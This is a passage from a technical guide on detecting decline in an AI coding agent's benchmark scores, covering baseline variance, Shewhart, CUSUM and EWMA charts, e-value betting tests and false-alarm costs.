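The simple binomial formula from earlier, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard deviation of 7.0 percentage points for 50 tasks with a 58 per cent pass rate. Marginlab seems to have used this formula, since a commenter quoted its daily threshold as ±14.0 points, which is two standard deviations.

The formula would be right if Marginlab drew 50 new tasks at random each day. Some days would then bring easy tasks and others hard ones. But if the tasks stay the same, their difficulty can't add to the daily variation. All that varies is whether the agent passes each one, and for many tasks the result is nearly certain. Here is an invented set of 50 tasks that also averages 58 per cent:

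| Number of tasks | Chance of passing each | Expected passes | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | 23.75 | 1.19 |
| 15 | 5% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 45% | 4.50 | 2.48 |
| 50 in total | 58% on average | 29.00 | 4.38 |

Each task adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, which is 4.38. The standard deviation is therefore 2.09 tasks, or 4.2 percentage points, well below 7.0. The ten uncertain tasks contribute over half of the variance.

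A threshold of ±14 points is therefore much too wide for this set, because a real drop of 10 points in one day would not cross it. The gap between the two formulas depends on the mix of pass rates. If all the tasks have pass rates between 30 and 80 per cent, as in a probe set chosen for sensitivity, the formulas give nearly the same result, about 4.8 and 5.0 points for 100 tasks.

The smaller figure applies only to repeat runs of these 50 tasks. A monitor can use it because monitoring compares the system with its own past performance on the same tasks. An estimate of how good Claude Code is at programming in general also has to account for chance in which tasks were included, so the larger figure is closer to the right one for that purpose.

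### Disturbances that affect a whole day

The figure of 4.2 also assumes that the tasks pass or fail independently, but in practice they share a network, a harness and a provider's servers. If a site that supplies software packages is down for an afternoon, every task that needs a package from it fails. Shared problems like this make the daily score vary more than the task-by-task calculation predicts.

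Suppose they have a standard deviation of 3 points. Variances add, so the daily score has a standard deviation of √(4.18² + 3²), or 5.1 points. Running more tasks on the same day does little about the shared part. The SWE-bench co-author recommended 300 tasks, run five or ten times a day and averaged. With ten runs and the same mix of difficulty, the independent part would shrink to about half a point, but a disturbance that lasts all day would still contribute its full 3 points. (Runs at different hours do average out disturbances that last only an hour or two.)

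Marginlab's 50 tasks cost roughly $100 to $150 a day at API prices, so the larger sample, with 30 to 60 times as many runs, would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day. Past a certain point, it is better to spend the money on running the tests on more days.

A team can measure how much scores vary between days by running the whole set several times on each day of the baseline period. Suppose it does four runs a day, and runs on the same day have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If this were the only source of variation, the daily averages would have a standard deviation of 4.2/√4, or 2.1 points. If their standard deviation is 3.7 points instead, the rest must come from differences between days, which have a standard deviation of √(3.7² − 2.1²), or about 3.0 points. With only one run a day, the team can't make this calculation directly.

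### Time of day and day of the week

Many users believe that models get worse at busy times. One person in the Hacker News thread reported poorer answers in the European afternoon, when Americans start work, but acknowledged that their own tiredness might be the cause. Others in the thread quoted a statement from Anthropic that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

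The most detailed test is Tschisgale and Wulff's *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). From August to October 2025, they gave a dated version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours, 6,930 times in all. The average score was 0.632 out of 1, with no significant upward or downward trend. But they concluded that daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the ten-answer averages, enough to move the score by 0.14 between peak and trough.

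That conclusion looks too strong. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so chance alone should give averages of ten a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.082. The published results imply a standard deviation of about 0.083, so the time of day explains very little of the variation. The researchers also found six peaks in their search for cycles, but they tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking significant in pure noise, so about four false peaks would be normal.

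*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 with one prompt over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, but average performance stayed fairly stable.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing measurements evenly over one or more full weeks, which is good advice even if the daily and weekly rhythms turn out to be small. It costs no more than doing the same number of runs on a Tuesday morning, and it protects the baseline if the provider behaves differently at weekends. A team that can do only one run a day should vary the hour, so that the baseline doesn't describe only performance at 9 a.m.

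People who run public trackers often read too much into daily changes in scores. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 100 everyday tests that costs less than $50 to run on all the models it covers. The researchers ran the tests once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026, found that performance "varies meaningfully day to day", and noted that the top three models often swapped places. But the score of a model that passes 80 of 100 tests can have a standard deviation of up to 4 points even if the model hasn't changed, so models a point or two apart will keep swapping places by chance. GardenBench's low price is still valuable, because a team could run something similar several times a day and find out how much of the variation is chance.

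### The baseline is an estimate too

The 58 per cent baseline in Marginlab's comparison comes from a limited number of runs, so it also has sampling error. A commenter on Hacker News objected that the tracker seemed not to account for this and to check only whether the new score fell outside a fixed band around the baseline.

A fall in pass rate is weaker evidence of decline when the baseline is itself an estimate. By the binomial formula, a pass rate of 58 per cent over 655 runs has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.93 points. If the baseline is exact, a fall of 4 points is 2.1 standard errors, and an unchanged system would show a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time. If the baseline comes from another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.73 points. The same fall is then only 1.5 standard errors, and an unchanged system would show it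 about 14 per cent of the time. Most researchers would call the fall significant only in the first case.

A longer baseline makes the fall easier to distinguish from chance. The fall would be 1.1 standard errors with a baseline of 250 runs, or five days, and 1.9 with 2,620 runs. Extending the baseline further adds little, because most of the remaining uncertainty is in the new results.

Marginlab's later thresholds appear to have the same weakness. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists them as ±4.8 points for 350 runs and ±2.3 points for 1,400. Quadrupling the runs roughly halves the threshold, as expected if the calculation treats the baseline as exact. If the threshold also allowed for a fixed error in the baseline, it would shrink more slowly.

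The commenter's objection makes the evidence for the January fall look weaker, but the repetition of tasks makes it look stronger. The next table accounts for both, using the invented mix of tasks from above and treating 655 runs as 13.1 days of 50 runs each. The last two columns give the size of a 4-point fall in standard errors.

| Source of daily scatter | Standard deviation of one day's score | Fall if baseline is exact | Fall if baseline has 655 runs |
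|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial formula | 7.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Same tasks, independent results | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Same tasks, plus daily disturbances of 3 points | 5.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Same tasks, plus daily disturbances of 5 points | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The same headline numbers could be fairly good or rather poor evidence of a decline. The pass rate of each task and the spread of the daily scores would resolve most of that uncertainty, and any tracker that stores its results can calculate both.

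The spread is harder to estimate than the average. If ten daily scores have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 7.7. With 28 scores, the range narrows to 3.3–5.7. AI Stupid Level's ten days are enough to start a detector, but they include only one or two weekends and give at best a rough estimate of the spread. Four weeks is a better minimum for a team that plans to use the baseline for months.

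### One bad day

A single outlier can widen a baseline's normal range enough to hide a later decline. If 27 days average 58 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.2, adding one day at 30 per cent lowers the average only to 57 but raises the standard deviation to 6.7. A lower limit set three standard deviations below the average then drops from about 45 to about 37, so a decline to 40 would no longer cross it.

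When a day's score is unusually low, the team should find out why before removing it. Removing every low score makes the baseline too narrow, so ordinary bad days then trigger false alarms. If the team's own test machine ran out of disk space, the score has nothing to do with the AI system and the team can drop it. If the provider's servers were failing, customers were affected too, so the team should keep the score in the file. It should leave that score out when calculating the alarm limits only if the failure counts as a fault that the monitor should catch in future, and it should write down the reason. If nobody can find a cause, the team should keep the score in the baseline.

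Unusually good days need the same check. A score of 90 per cent may mean that the grader accepted empty answers.

### When the decline began before the baseline

People often start monitoring because they already suspect a problem, which is the worst time to record what is normal.

Marginlab's chart starts on 8 January 2026, although Anthropic released the model, Opus 4.5, in late November. One commenter wondered whether 8 January was an unusually high point, which would make the later fall look bigger than it was. Another thought complaints about Claude after the Christmas holidays had probably prompted the tracker. If those complaints were justified, the 58 per cent was already too low, and the real fall was larger than 4 points. The chart has no scores from December, so it can't show which commenter was right.

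Suppose a system used to score 70 and has been losing a point a week for four weeks when the team starts recording a baseline. The next four weekly scores are 66, 65, 64 and 63, so the baseline average is 64.5. When the score reaches 58, the system has lost 12 points, but the monitor shows a loss of 6.5. If the decline had finished before the recording began, the monitor would show no loss.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran into an extreme case of this problem. Three language models had to keep track of things like budgets and warehouse stock through 100-turn conversations, with a question at every turn. In some conversations the questions got harder at a set point, and detectors had to notice the change. Şenol used the conversations where difficulty stayed the same to define normal performance and set the alarm thresholds.

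But the models got worse in those conversations as well. Overall, accuracy fell from about 60 per cent in the first five turns to about 10 per cent after turn 20, because the models lost track as the conversation grew. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no period of stable performance to record. Most versions of the monitor that tracked accuracy had no threshold that kept false alarms to the 5 per cent target. Detectors based on other measures, such as whether repeated answers agreed, caught at most 11 per cent of the planned changes within 33 turns.

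Şenol then replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. Accuracy in conversations that stayed easy then remained between 82 and 86 per cent over turns 21 to 100, which made a proper baseline possible. But a CUSUM chart of accuracy caught only 6 of 18 planned changes with one model and 1 of 18 with another, partly because the monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40 and the first change came at turn 34. A later version, which used the first 30 turns as its baseline, caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes with each model. With one of the models, it also raised an alarm in 3 of 12 conversations where the difficulty hadn't changed.

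Twelve unchanged conversations are too few to check a false-alarm rate. Şenol calculates that if none of the twelve sets off an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. By the same formula, at least 59 unchanged conversations with no alarms are needed to bring that limit below 5 per cent.

For a model behind an endpoint, the first check is whether its scores trend downwards during the baseline period. This check catches only fast declines. With 28 daily scores and a standard deviation of 4.2 points, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.7 points a week, so a loss of one point a week could easily go unnoticed.

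Evidence from before the baseline period is more useful. If the provider still offers an older dated version of the model, the team can run the probes on that too. The company that reads invoices may have records of how many needed correction by hand last autumn, which it can compare with the current number. Without such evidence, the team can still use the baseline to detect further decline, but it should label the record "level in March" rather than "normal".

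### Locking the record

The team should finalize the baseline before it sees the first result of the monitoring period. Otherwise, when a later score looks bad, someone is likely to find a reason to drop an inconvenient day from the baseline, or to keep one that prevents an alarm.

The locked file should hold the average score, the spread within and between days, the pass rate of every task, the number of runs and their exact times, the raw answers, the versions of everything the team froze, and a list of excluded results with reasons. People most often leave out the per-task pass rates, and without them nobody can work out later whether the daily scatter should have been 4 points or 7. If the team replaces the baseline, it should keep the old file and give the new one its own date.

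## Setting the alarm

A team with a locked baseline might test each day's score at the 5 per cent level, the usual standard in science, and raise an alarm whenever the result is significant. If the system is healthy, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the team would get one about every 20 days. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent.

Testing all the results so far as one pool every day only slows the build-up of false alarms. The chance of at least one reaches about 25 per cent after 20 days and 37 per cent after 100, and keeps rising towards certainty. The 5 per cent level applies to a single test on a fixed amount of data, but monitoring has no planned end. It makes more sense to choose an acceptable average run length, such as a year between false alarms, and calculate the alarm limits from that.

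Suppose a system runs 50 probe tasks a day and passes 58 per cent of them. By the binomial formula, its daily scores have a standard deviation (σ) of 7.0 percentage points. The team wants to detect a lasting fall to 54 per cent, a drop of 4 points or 0.57σ, and will accept one false alarm per 370 days.

### A limit on each day's score

Shewhart's chart compares each score with a fixed limit. A team that cares only about decline sets the limit at the baseline mean minus Lσ, where L is the number of standard deviations a score must fall to raise an alarm. One false alarm per 370 days means a daily false-alarm probability of 1/370, or 0.0027. If scores are normally distributed, this gives L = 2.78 and a limit of 58 − 2.78 × 7.0, or about 38.5 per cent.

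After the fall to 54, the limit is 2.78 − 0.57 = 2.21σ below the new average. Each day's score then has a probability of 0.0136 of falling below the limit, so the average delay before the alarm is 1/0.0136, or about 74 days.

The team can't set the alarm to give exactly one false alarm per 370 days, because the number of tasks passed is always a whole number. By the exact binomial calculation, an alarm at 19 passes or fewer gives one false alarm per 291 days on average, and an alarm at 18 or fewer gives one per 712 days.

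If the team goes back to the 5 per cent limit but acts only after two bad days in a row, the fall to 54 takes about 57 days to detect instead of 74. False alarms then come every 420 days on average. The improvement comes from using yesterday's score as well as today's.

### Adding up the shortfalls

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM chart, which adds up evidence of a decline over as many days as necessary. Each day's evidence is a ratio that compares how probable the day's score would be after the decline with how probable it would be if nothing had changed.

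Let y be the day's shortfall in standard deviations, (baseline mean − score)/σ, and let δ be the decline the team wants to catch, in the same units. If scores follow a bell curve, the probability of a shortfall y is proportional to exp(−y²/2) before the decline and to exp(−(y − δ)²/2) after it. The logarithm of the second divided by the first is δ(y − δ/2), which is positive when y is greater than δ/2. A score is therefore evidence of decline if it is more than halfway from the old average to the new one, and evidence against decline if it is less than halfway.

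Logarithms of ratios add up from day to day, so the team can keep a running total of y − δ/2. Nobody knows on which day a decline will start, and good scores from before that day shouldn't count against it. Page's chart therefore returns the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (baseline mean − xₜ)/σ − k)

Here xₜ is the score on day t. The chart raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds the decision limit h, which sets how much evidence an alarm requires. The chart subtracts the reference value k from each shortfall, and the best choice for k is δ/2, half the decline the team wants to catch.

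In the example, k is 2 points (0.29σ) and h is 43 points (6.14σ). Someone could run this chart with pencil and paper. Each day, they take the shortfall below 58, subtract 2, add the result to the running total, and replace a negative total with zero.

| Day | Score | 58 − score − 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 62 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 56 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 48 | 8 | 14 |

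The alarm goes off when the total passes 43. The day after the total was last zero is a good estimate of when the decline began, which helps in looking for the cause.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a course of university lectures, gives a formula by the statistician David Siegmund for the average run length of such a chart:

average run length ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

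With k = 0.2865 and h = 6.144, b is 7.31 and 2kb is 4.19. The formula gives (65.96 − 4.19 − 1)/0.164, or 370 days. The same formula gives the delay after a fall of δ when k − δ, here −0.2865, replaces k. That delay is (0.015 + 4.19 − 1)/0.164, or 19.5 days. With the same rate of false alarms, the CUSUM detects the decline almost four times as fast as the Shewhart limit.

The 19.5 days are an average, and a delay of 10 or 35 days would not be unusual. The formula is a good approximation for values of k up to about 1. For the final design, a team can get more exact figures from free software. R Documentation's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* describes a function for scores that follow a bell curve, and Quantargo's *Calculation of Average Run Length for discrete CUSUM schemes* describes one for counts of passes and failures.

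### Large falls, small falls and more tasks

A CUSUM works best on declines of the size it was designed to detect. In the next table, k stays at 2 points and h at 43 while the size of the decline varies.

| Lasting fall | Shewhart limit, average days to alarm | CUSUM, average days to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 370 |
| 2 points | 159 | 53 |
| 4 points | 74 | 19.5 |
| 8 points | 20 | 8 |
| 20 points | 2 | 3 |

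The Shewhart limit does better only for very large falls. As Bourazas points out, it is a CUSUM with h = 0, so one day's evidence is enough to raise the alarm. Under the rule that k should be half the decline, a limit at 2.78σ is ideal for a fall of 5.6σ, which here is from 58 per cent to about 19 per cent.

Many teams run a CUSUM chart alongside a chart with a fixed limit. If a system's score falls to 20 per cent overnight, the CUSUM gains 36 points on the first day, which is not quite enough to raise the alarm. A fixed limit at 30 per cent, four standard deviations below the mean, would raise the alarm a day earlier than the CUSUM and almost never give a false one.

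Running more tasks each day reduces σ, which shortens the delay. Each row of the table has its own k and h, chosen to keep false alarms at one per 370 days.

| Tasks a day | σ in points | Shewhart delay in days | CUSUM delay in days | Tasks run during the CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0 | 74 | 19.5 | 975 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 41 | 11.7 | 1,170 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 20 | 6.9 | 1,380 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 1,580 |

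A Shewhart chart needs 200 tasks a day to perform as well as a CUSUM chart with 50. Switching to a CUSUM chart costs nothing, so it should come before paying for more tasks.

Measuring σ properly also requires no extra resources. A team that runs the same 50 tasks every day may find that the standard deviation is closer to 4.2 points than 7.0. A CUSUM designed for 4.2 points would detect the fall in about 9 days. If disturbances that affect the whole day raise the standard deviation to 5.1, detection would take about 12 days. Many chemical processes have the same kind of disturbance, and *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) recommends monitoring such processes with charts that combine results over time.

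### A running average

S. W. Roberts proposed another way of combining results in 1959. His EWMA chart follows a weighted average of all the scores so far:

Zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

The average usually starts at the baseline mean. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest score. With λ = 0.05, today's score has a weight of 5 per cent, yesterday's 4.75 per cent, and the score from 20 days ago 1.8 per cent. With λ = 1, earlier scores have no weight and the chart is the same as Shewhart's.

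Averaging reduces the scatter, so the limits are closer to the mean than on a Shewhart chart. After a long run of scores they settle at

baseline mean ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

The average varies less in the first days, so an exact calculation multiplies the square root by √(1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ). As in Shewhart's chart, a larger L makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

Lucas and Saccucci calculated run lengths for many combinations of λ and L. All the charts in this selection have upper and lower limits and give, on average, one false alarm per 500 readings.

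| λ | L | Readings to detect 0.5σ | Readings to detect 1σ | Readings to detect 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shewhart) | 3.09 | 201 | 54.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 48.2 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.10 | 2.81 | 31.3 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.62 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 3.5 |

Small values of λ are best for small shifts. To choose λ and L, Lucas and Saccucci fix the acceptable rate of false alarms and the size of shift they want to catch, look up the pair that detects that shift fastest, and then check how the pair performs on shifts of other sizes.

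For the system that passes 58 per cent, the lower limit with λ = 0.05 is 58 − 2.62 × 7.0 × 0.16, or 55.1 per cent. Interpolating in the full table gives a delay of about 24 days in detecting the fall to 54 per cent. A two-sided CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms takes about 25 days by Siegmund's formula. Both take longer than 19.5 days because they must also detect improvements and because the team now accepts fewer false alarms. Lucas and Saccucci also found little practical difference between the two methods and suggest staying with whichever an organisation already uses.

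The EWMA is easier to explain to colleagues, since its value is an estimate of the current pass rate. Its weakness is inertia. If a run of lucky scores has pushed the average up to 60 just before a decline, the average has to come back down before it can signal the decline. The CUSUM avoids this because its total can't go below zero.

Either chart can begin with a head start, which is useful after a repair that may not have worked. The team restarts a CUSUM halfway to the limit instead of at zero. In one of Lucas and Saccucci's examples, this cut the time to detect a remaining 1σ shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the interval between false alarms fell only from 465 to 430.

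### Why the CUSUM is hard to beat

Page arrived at his chart by practical reasoning, and the proof that it was the best possible came later. The mathematician Gary Lorden supplied the criterion in 1971, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries*. He judged a rule by its worst average delay in detecting a change, considering every day on which the change might occur and every possible history of scores before it.

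Lorden showed that as false alarms become very rare, no rule with the same average run length has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure, even when false alarms are not rare. A CUSUM's expected delay is longest when its total is at zero as the change begins, so the 19.5 days in the example is already the worst case.

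In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call Lorden's criterion pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful scores before the change. They also note that Shewhart's chart is optimal in a different sense, because it has the highest chance of detecting a change on the day it occurs.

Making false alarms rarer also slows detection. According to the theory, the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the average evidence from each day after the change. That evidence is δ²/2 for a bell curve, or 0.164 in the example. Making false alarms ten times as rare, one per 3,700 days, therefore adds only about two weeks to the delay, for a total of 33 days.

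The proof assumes that results are independent, and that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. Real monitors never quite meet these conditions. The size of the decline is usually a guess. A wrong guess is tolerable, as the table of declines above shows, but mistakes about the system's normal performance do more damage.

### Correlated results and a poor baseline

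Daily scores are correlated if bad days tend to follow bad days, as when a server fault lasts three days. Bourazas describes a CUSUM designed for one false alarm per 200 readings. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, false alarms come every 38 readings. If the deviations tend to alternate, so that a high score follows a low one, false alarms come only every 743 readings.

When each day's score depends partly on the previous day's, the usual remedy is to predict each score from the one before, using the pattern in the baseline, and chart the prediction errors. But this also hides part of a lasting decline. If half of each deviation carries over to the next day, a lasting fall of 4 points produces an error of 4 points on the first day and only about 2 on each later day, because the prediction has partly adjusted to the lower scores. Charting weekly averages is simpler and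 hides less of the decline if disturbances last only a day or two.

An error in the baseline mean has a similar effect, because it adds to the CUSUM's total every day. Suppose the team recorded 59 per cent when the true average was 58. A CUSUM designed for one false alarm per 370 days would then give one per 122. A Shewhart limit would give one per 240 with the same error, so the CUSUM, which is more sensitive, needs a more accurate baseline. If the recorded figure is a point too low, false alarms drop to one per 1,430 days, but the fall to 54 takes 30 days to detect.

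Errors of this size are common. With 28 days of baseline and a daily standard deviation of 7.0, the recorded average has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it will be at least a point too high about 22 per cent of the time.

Underestimating the spread is just as harmful. If the team assumes a standard deviation of 4.2 points and daily disturbances make it 5.1, the false alarm rate rises from one per 370 days to one per 111. The team can test the finished chart on baseline days left out of the calculation of its limits. Several alarms in a few weeks mean that the average, the spread or the assumption of independence is wrong.

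Software libraries for machine learning often include the CUSUM under another name, the Page–Hinkley test. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, explain that the two are mathematically equivalent but set up differently. In quality control, the reference is a target or a mean from the baseline period, while in machine learning it is most often the average of all results so far, and writers there give little attention to the spread. That average falls as the system declines, just as a moving baseline does. After 28 days at 58 per cent and 20 at 54 per cent, for example, it is 56.3 per cent. A team that uses such a library should check whether the library allows a fixed reference.

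### Evidence as winnings in a bet

Run lengths describe averages over many false alarms. E-values can give a team a stronger guarantee about a single question, such as whether a new model version is worse than the old one, and let the team check the results at any time. An e-value is the money a gambler would have after starting with 1 unit and betting against the claim that nothing has changed.

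For pass-or-fail tasks, a simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by 0.54/0.58, or 0.931, after each pass and by 0.46/0.42, or 1.095, after each failure. If the true pass rate is still 58 per cent, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.58 × (0.54/0.58) + 0.42 × (0.46/0.42) = 0.54 + 0.46 = 1. A day with 27 passes out of 50 multiplies the money by 1.18, and a day with 29 passes by 0.85.

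In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 unit cannot raise the expected amount above 1 by choosing when to stop. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 units and has probability P of ever getting there. The expected amount is then at least 20P, so P is at most 1/20. In general, if nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. The team can therefore check after every task, for as long as it likes, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 20 units is still at most 5 per cent.

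Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, considers sequential methods a natural fit for language models because people prompt them repeatedly and select which outputs to use. Under these conditions, an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level no longer keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent.

A guarantee that covers all future time makes the betting test slow to detect late changes. If the system is in decline from the first day, the gambler's money grows by about 18 per cent on a typical day, going from 1 unit to 20 in roughly 18 days. But while the system is healthy, the money shrinks at a similar rate. After 200 healthy days almost nothing is left, and the gambler would need about 200 days of system decline to get back to 1 unit.

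For continuous monitoring, a team can start a new bet of 1 unit every day and keep the old ones running. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops this into a general method whose guarantees don't depend on a bell curve or any other particular distribution. If the bets are fair, the expected total after t days is t units, since the gambler has put in t units. A team that raises an alarm when the total reaches 370 will therefore go at least 370 days on average before a false alarm. This guarantee covers the average run length and no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm.

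A variant that uses the largest single bet instead of the total is a CUSUM with a different threshold. Page's chart with h = 6.14 raises an alarm when the largest bet reaches about 34 units. Waiting for 370 units is safe without calculating run lengths, but by Siegmund's formula it lengthens the delay from 19.5 to 34 days. Adding up all the bets is less conservative, because the expected total exactly equals the number of days.

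The gambler also doesn't need to know how large the decline will be. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes splitting the stake among several bets, each suited to a different change. Half the stake could go on a fall to 54 per cent and half on a fall to 46, and the guarantee would still hold.

The gambler needs the right baseline. Suppose the true pass rate is 58 per cent, but the team sets the baseline at 59 and bets on a fall to 55. The average multiplier is then slightly above 1 for each task and about 1.09 for a day of 50 tasks. After a month, the expected amount is nearly 12 units, even though the system has not declined.

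In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) address this for text and images by estimating the odds from examples recorded before any change. They prove that the guarantee holds in the limit as the number of examples grows, and in their experiments 30 were enough. However, 30 would probably be too few for a chart that has to run for a year and detect a loss of 4 points, because a small error in the odds compounds every day.

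Their method can change its bet as it learns. In one test, they increased the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52 to 88 per cent. A language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and the method bet on those whose answers seemed to be shifting. It raised the alarm sooner than monitors that used a fixed measure, including one that had been given a description of the right topic.

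### Many charts at once

Teams usually have more than one chart. For example, a team that tracks accuracy, refusals, answer length and tool calls for five tasks has 20 charts. If each chart gives one false alarm per 370 days, the team can expect a false alarm about every 18.5 days, slightly more often than with the daily 5 per cent test.

When a team runs several charts, their false alarm rates add up. Bourazas states that for a two-sided CUSUM, 1/(average run length) is the sum of 1/(average run length) for its upper and lower halves. The same sum is a good approximation for independent charts. If the measures move together, several charts may give a false alarm on the same day, and the sum then overstates the number of separate incidents.

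To keep the overall rate at one false alarm per 370 days, each of the 20 charts needs an average run length of 20 × 370, or 7,400 days. For the CUSUM in the example, h rises from 6.14 to 11.2 and the detection delay grows from 19.5 to 37 days. The Shewhart limit L rises to 3.64, and its delay grows from 74 days to more than 900. A team with many charts therefore has even more reason to use a CUSUM or an EWMA.

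With e-values, the team can average the totals from all 20 charts and compare the average with 370. This needs no correction and works even if the measures are correlated. But if only one measure changes, its total has to reach about 7,400 to lift the average to 370. That takes about 18 extra days, almost the same added delay as with the CUSUM.

A simpler solution is to let only a few charts raise alarms. One chart could follow the overall pass rate and another the refusals, while the other 18 are there to consult after an alarm. Those 18 need no correction because they can't raise false alarms. However, a decline confined to one kind of task may be too diluted in the overall score to raise an alarm, so any task whose failure would be serious needs its own chart that can raise one.

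Some charts track the spread of the results instead of their average. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) applies one EWMA to a prediction model's largest errors and another to the variability of its errors, because a fault in one small region of the data may barely change the average. For an AI agent, a second chart that tracks spread could detect that performance has become erratic even though the mean score has stayed at 58.

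### What an alarm is worth

One false alarm per 370 days is a convention that comes from Shewhart's limits at three standard deviations. A team can choose a better rate by comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a day of undetected decline. The manual for SAS statistical software lists this economic approach as one of three ways to design a CUSUM, along with choosing run lengths and choosing error probabilities.

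If investigating a false alarm costs $1,000 in staff time and the system has two real 4-point declines a year, the expected yearly cost is $1,000 times the expected number of false alarms that year, plus the cost of two detection delays. The table uses the 50-task CUSUM and varies h.

| Days between false alarms | Average delay in days | Yearly cost if a day of decline costs $200 | Yearly cost if it costs $1,000 |
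|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 8.9 | $11,700 | $26,000 |
| 100 | 12.6 | $8,700 | $28,800 |
| 200 | 16.1 | $8,300 | $34,100 |
| 370 | 19.5 | $8,800 | $40,000 |
| 1,000 | 25.2 | $10,500 | $50,800 |

If an undetected decline costs $200 a day, any setting that averages one false alarm per 100 to 370 days costs nearly the same, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. At $1,000 a day, the team should accept a false alarm every six or seven weeks, because the conventional setting of one per 370 days would cost $14,000 a year more. It should also reconsider the number of tasks. Going from 50 to 100 a day while keeping false alarms at one per 370 days would detect a decline nearly 8 days sooner and save almost $16,000 a year, before the cost of the extra tasks.

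The calculation doesn't account for how frequent false alarms lead people to stop investigating alarms properly. A team that has dismissed seven false alarms in a row may also dismiss the eighth when it is real, and the decline then goes undetected until somebody complains.

The Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a closely related problem exactly in 1963. He assumed that a change has the same chance of beginning each day until it happens, and he assigned a penalty to each false alarm and each day of delay. As Karunamuni and Zhang explain in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change*, the best rule is to update the probability of a change after every result, and to raise the alarm once the probability that it has already happened passes a fixed level determined by the penalties. The rule needs an estimate of how often declines occur, and a team that has just begun monitoring doesn't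 have one. Until it does, it can try several plausible rates in the cost table and see whether the best setting changes much.

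## Detecting slow decline

The detection delays calculated so far apply to a system that gets worse overnight and stays at its new level. Slow decline is harder to catch because no single week looks much worse than the one before.

Suppose a team runs 350 probes on a system each week. The system passes 58 per cent of them during the baseline period, and its pass rate then falls by half a percentage point a week. By the binomial formula, each weekly score has a standard deviation of 2.64 percentage points.

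### Half a point a week

Comparing each week's score with the last, the most obvious check, would probably miss a decline of half a point a week. Both scores vary by chance, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 2.64, or 3.7 points, which is more than seven times the real change. If the team raises an alarm when the score drops by three of these standard errors in a week, it will get one about every 740 weeks when nothing is wrong and about every 480 weeks during the decline, but the system would be passing no tasks after 116 weeks.

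Averaging several past weeks gives a steadier reference, but the gap stays small unless the window is long.

| Reference | Expected gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous week | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Previous 4 weeks | 1.25 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Previous 12 weeks | 3.25 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Previous 26 weeks | 6.75 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Fixed baseline, in week 16 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
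| Fixed baseline, in week 26 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

In the first four rows, the gap stops growing once the whole window lies within the decline. A 26-week window looks nearly good enough only if the team takes the spread from the original baseline. Many programs also recalculate the spread from the window, and the downward trend then raises it from 2.6 points to about 4.6. A limit three standard deviations below the window's average would then be nearly 14 points below it, twice the expected gap.

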